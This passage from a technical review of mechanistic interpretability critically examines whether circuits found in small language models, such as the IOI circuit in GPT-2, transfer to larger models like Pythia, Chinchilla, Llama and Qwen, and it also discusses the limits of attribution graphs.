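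Sun also reports that stability predicts generalisation when models evaluate logical expressions and answer questions about sports. Asking a model to reason step by step can also make its circuits more stable, he finds. He suggests that unstable circuits may cause failures to generalise. The addition results do not establish this, because the difficulty of a subtask could affect both measurements. An edge's score is the performance lost when that edge is removed, and a model that does badly has less performance to lose. Comparing subtasks on which the model is equally accurate would help distinguish between the two explanations.

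## Whether findings from small models hold for larger ones

Most of the detailed work on circuits concerns GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, while current models can have thousands of times as many. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether circuits generalize "across models, architectures, and training regimes".

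| What transfers | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Components | the heads that copy the name in IOI also copy the answer in another task | ablating the same heads damages both tasks |
| Algorithm | a larger model also detects the repeated name and suppresses it, but with other heads | each step passes ablation tests in the larger model |
| Methods | EAP-IG finds a faithful circuit in the larger model, whatever that circuit computes | the new circuit passes the usual tests |

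Claims about components are clearest within a single model, because an attention head in one model has no exact counterpart in another. Comparing components across models requires a rule for matching them.

Methods for finding circuits run easily on models of different sizes. *CircuitKIT* (2026) applied EAP-IG to six model families, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, without tuning it to any of them. The slowest run took about six minutes. But a method can run on a model without finding a good circuit. EAP-IG failed to find good circuits in the larger models tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

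### The argument against transfer

The sceptical argument combines points from several papers:

1. The discovered circuits that came nearest to passing strict tests were in toy models.
2. Larger models use more components for a task and have more redundancy.
3. When researchers report that a larger model uses the same algorithm, they rarely test this as strictly as they tested the original circuit.
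4. A circuit found in a small model is therefore weak evidence about how a large model does the same task.

The first premise is based on the results of Shi and colleagues, who found that the Induction circuit, from a two-layer model, passed more of the strict tests than any other discovered circuit they examined. But they compared only four such circuits, none from a model larger than GPT-2 small, and used a different ablation for Induction, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

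*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) disputes the second premise, which it describes as the field's standard assumption: "Larger models are expected to develop more redundant representations". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the premise. In the Pythia family, the number of heads and MLPs in a circuit rose with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. But larger models also have more components. Pythia-160M has 156 heads and MLPs and Pythia-1.4B has 408, so a circuit that took up the same share of each would be 2.6 times as large in the second. The correlations therefore don't show that circuits become more redundant as models grow.

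Tigges and colleagues also support the third premise. They describe Wang and colleagues' completeness test as "seldom used due to its complexity and computational cost", and they used simpler checks when comparing models.

Few experiments have tested whether large models use the same algorithms as small ones, so the question remains open.

### Reusing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

The first evidence that findings transfer to larger models came in 2023 and 2024. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described. But the negative name mover head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the repeated name, so it helps the model get the right answer instead of working against it.

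The second task was Colored Objects, in which the model sees one solved example and then a question such as "There is a red cup, a blue pen and a green ball. What color is the pen?" It has to copy one of the listed colours, much as it copies a name in IOI. Path patching gave a circuit for each task, and 25 of the 32 heads found in either circuit (78%) were in both. Mover heads copy the answer in both tasks. Inhibition heads steer their attention away from the wrong name in IOI, while "content gatherer" heads steer it towards the right colour in Colored Objects.

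GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three listed colours in the Colored Objects task, but it answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing among the three would give about 33%. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were active but attending to the wrong words. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours.

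| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| negative mover head | 78.1% |
| three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence that the circuit transferred, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The negative mover head also directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers would improve accuracy regardless of the rest of the circuit.

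The effect on the mover heads is more informative because it tests part of the IOI explanation, in which inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the words that the inhibition heads attend to. After the adjustment, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This supports the claim that one part of the IOI algorithm works the same way in a larger model and on a different task.

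The overlap in components did not persist as model size increased further. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task in two larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, but they were no longer among the most important. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more possible paths, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

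### The same steps across training and size

Tigges and colleagues examined whether an algorithm can persist while the model components that implement it change. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training. At each point, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost that role at about 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads took over.

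To check whether the IOI algorithm stayed the same, they divided it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that information to the heads near the output, and choosing the answer. For each step they measured

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{effect of ablating the proposed heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that feeds the same step}}$$

where the effect is the change in logit difference. A high share means that most of what matters at that step passes through heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that choose the answer, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also stayed stable during training once the circuit had formed.

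This is good evidence that the same broad steps recur, but the test is lenient. Tigges and colleagues included a head only if it behaved like the expected type and ablating it reduced the logit difference, so high shares are partly a result of the selection. A share of 50% also means that another mechanism could be equally important. The measure doesn't show whether the proposed heads could do the task alone.

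Models that use "the same algorithm" can still differ in some ways. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, which the larger models use to detect the repeated name. Heads that lower the score of repeated words help Pythia but hurt GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

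### The Chinchilla study

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether circuit analysis methods would work on a much larger model. They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

The researchers first calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the right letter's score. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To test these components, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the components' values with those from another question with a different answer. The model then mostly gave the second question's answer.

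Restoring signals is a less strict test than isolating a circuit. Lieberum and colleagues explain that their method finds a cross-section of the circuit rather than every component in it. The 45 components are only the last stage, and they give only preliminary evidence about the earlier stages.

The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. How strongly a head attends to each of the four letters depends on how well its query matches the key at that letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels.

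| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| different punctuation between items, or no introduction | almost no difference |
| random capital letters instead of A to D | about a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| the numbers 1 to 4 | the heads apparently contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself does the task poorly |

The explanation is only partial, because the heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the letter that labels it. Existing methods could find important components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but working out what those components compute was harder.

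The Chinchilla study can't show whether a circuit transfers from a smaller model, because the smaller models could not do the task. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the full model. In two 2026 papers on transfer between models, Shao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that algorithms can persist across scale, and Xu says it found different heads performing the same task. The study did not compare any pair of circuits that could support either claim.

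### Learning to transfer a circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, try to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. They start with a list of importance scores $s_S$, one for each head and MLP in the small model, and learn a matrix $W$ that converts it into a list for the large model:

$$\hat s_L=s_S W,\qquad m_L=\sigma(\hat s_L)$$

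The function $\sigma$ turns each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that component's clean signal to restore in a run on the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts $W$ so that the large model's output stays close to its normal output while $m_L$ restores as little as possible.

If Shao and colleagues train and test $W$ on the same task, it could simply learn the large model's circuit and make little use of the small model's scores. Their zero-shot experiment avoids this by training $W$ on five tasks and predicting the circuit for a sixth. From Llama-3 with 1 billion parameters to the version with 3 billion, the predicted circuits had an average CPR of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained matrix. (CPR is one of the MIB benchmark's scores, and higher is better.)

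The next table gives their results for multiple-choice questions, using the best available training setting for each pair. The published recovery figure divides the transferred circuit's score by the directly found circuit's score. Since even an untrained matrix scores about 0.25, the last column subtracts that baseline from both scores.

| Transfer | Untrained matrix | Transferred circuit | Direct search | Published recovery | Recovery above baseline |
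|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Very little transfers in Qwen-2.5 after the correction. Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap between models grows, but the table only partly supports this. The transferred circuits score about the same in all three Llama pairs. Recovery falls because direct search works twice as well in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the 3-billion one. The 103% figure therefore partly reflects a weak direct search.

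To test whether the small model's scores matter, Shao and colleagues shuffled them among its components before applying the trained matrix. For multiple-choice questions, this lowered the CPR from 0.48 to 0.27, so the result does depend on which components were important in the small model. For IOI, the field's most studied task, it lowered the CPR only from 0.31 to 0.28. The evidence for transfer is therefore weakest on IOI, although direct search also reached only 0.28 there.

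Even a successful transfer of this kind only helps locate a circuit. It shows that knowing which components matter in one model helps predict which matter in another, but not what algorithm either set of components implements.

### One task in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. The first two are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its about 7 billion parameters for each token.

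Xu selected heads by where they attend. For example, name mover candidates were heads that, at the end of an IOI prompt, attended more to "Mary" than to either mention of "John". Candidates for S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name in GPT-2 small, attended mainly to "John". Xu then mean-ablated each group and measured how often the right name was still the most likely next word. The figures are changes in percentage points. Brackets show the average change for ten random sets of heads from the same layers, where Xu reports one.

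| Heads removed | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| name mover candidates | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

A different group mattered most in each model. In Pythia, the name mover candidates had the expected attention pattern, but removing them made the model slightly better at the task. An attention pattern therefore doesn't show that a head causes the behaviour. Xu concludes that the method transfers across pipelines but the specific circuit it identifies does not.

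Another of Xu's results suggests that the name mover candidates in Pythia do matter. Removing the S-inhibition candidates alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, but removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. The name mover candidates may be a backup, which tests that remove one group at a time would miss. Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition candidates left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

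These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers important throughout the Pythia family. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference, whereas Xu selected heads by attention and then tested them.

Across IOI and three other tasks, Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared the same most important group "at the same effect size". That condition weakens the finding, because two combinations could share a most important group and still count as different. In a task about remembering which city each person lives in, for example, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, but removing them caused drops of 32 and 38 points respectively.

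The study used only one trained copy of each model, so it can't show whether the differences come from the architecture, the training data or chance. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of the IOI prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the many studies in which the model does the task well, and suggests that something about the prompts or the setup was unusual.

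### Whether architecture matters more than size

Venkatesh argues that how a model's attention is organised affects its circuits more than the model's size does. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B: heads removed | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B: heads removed |
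|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | no circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(The paper's text gives eight, not one, for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model.) The number did not rise steadily with model size in either family, which is evidence against a simple version of the second premise.

But if removing one head disables a model, the model's circuit isn't necessarily small. In the two larger Qwen models, the vital head for IOI and factual recall is in the first attention layer. Xu found that first-layer heads often do general processing of the input, so removing any five of them can ruin performance. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule out the possibility that the vital head does this general processing. Also, one shared key–value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B serves six query heads, so disabling it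 does more than disabling one head in Pythia.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found the reverse pattern. Intervening on a single head changed up to 43–63% of answers in models with ordinary attention, but only 20% in those with grouped-query attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data and other respects. Isolating the effect of the attention type would require training models that are otherwise identical.

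*Convergence Without Understanding* predicts that findings about how models process input, such as induction heads, should carry over, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. It bases this on the similarity of the models' internal representations, which scored 0.875 before the layers where they settle on an answer and 0.274 after, on a scale with a maximum of 1. It did not test the prediction on any circuit. However, late heads that copy the answer did recur in GPT-2 medium and Pythia.

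### Attribution graphs

Some researchers who work on large models no longer look for a subgraph of the model's own heads and MLPs. They analyse a substitute that is easier to read. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, the attribution graph, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and applied it to one of the company's Claude models. It is made for one prompt at a time:

1. The researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It uses a large number of learned features, few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a word's being the name of a city.
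2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling applied by layer normalisation. The substitute uses these recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's.
4. With attention and scaling fixed, features influence one another linearly. The researchers can then calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

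The substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt because the error terms correct every mistake the transcoder makes. The match is therefore not evidence of faithfulness in the sense used for circuits. The substitute's reliance on the error terms is what matters, and two scores measure it.

The replacement score traces influence on the output back to where it starts, which is always an input token or an error term. If $I$ is the total influence from each source, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, then

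$$\text{replacement}=\frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}}+I_{\text{errors}}}$$

The completeness score instead looks at each feature's immediate inputs:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $t$ runs over the features and the output, $I_t$ is the influence of $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself), and $e_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from error terms. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

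Suppose a chain of four features connects an input token to the output. Each feature, and the output, gets 90% of its input from the previous link and 10% from an error term. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is only $0.9^5\approx0.59$, because only routes that start at the token count towards it. A graph can therefore explain most of each step but much less of the whole computation.

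These scores measure how much of the substitute's computation remains unexplained, not whether the original model computes its answer in the same way. Suppose a model adds two numbers by a general rule, but the transcoder has learned a separate feature for every pair of numbers. The transcoder could reproduce the MLPs' outputs without error, so both scores would be 1, but the graph would describe a lookup table instead of the rule.

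The completeness score is also largely unrelated to the completeness test of Wang and colleagues. Calculating it involves no ablation, so it can't reveal a backup that becomes active only after damage.

Attribution graphs are also limited because they hold attention patterns fixed. In IOI, the crucial step is getting the name mover heads to attend to "Mary". An attribution graph could show the name being copied to the output but not why the heads attended to it, and could still get high scores. Later work at Anthropic extends the method to explain attention patterns.

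Researchers test a graph against the original model by suppressing or strengthening a feature in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This resembles an ablation test on a circuit, but it checks only the edges and prompts the researchers choose. A graph of features is also hard to compare with a circuit of heads from GPT-2 small. Both could pass their own tests without describing the same algorithm.
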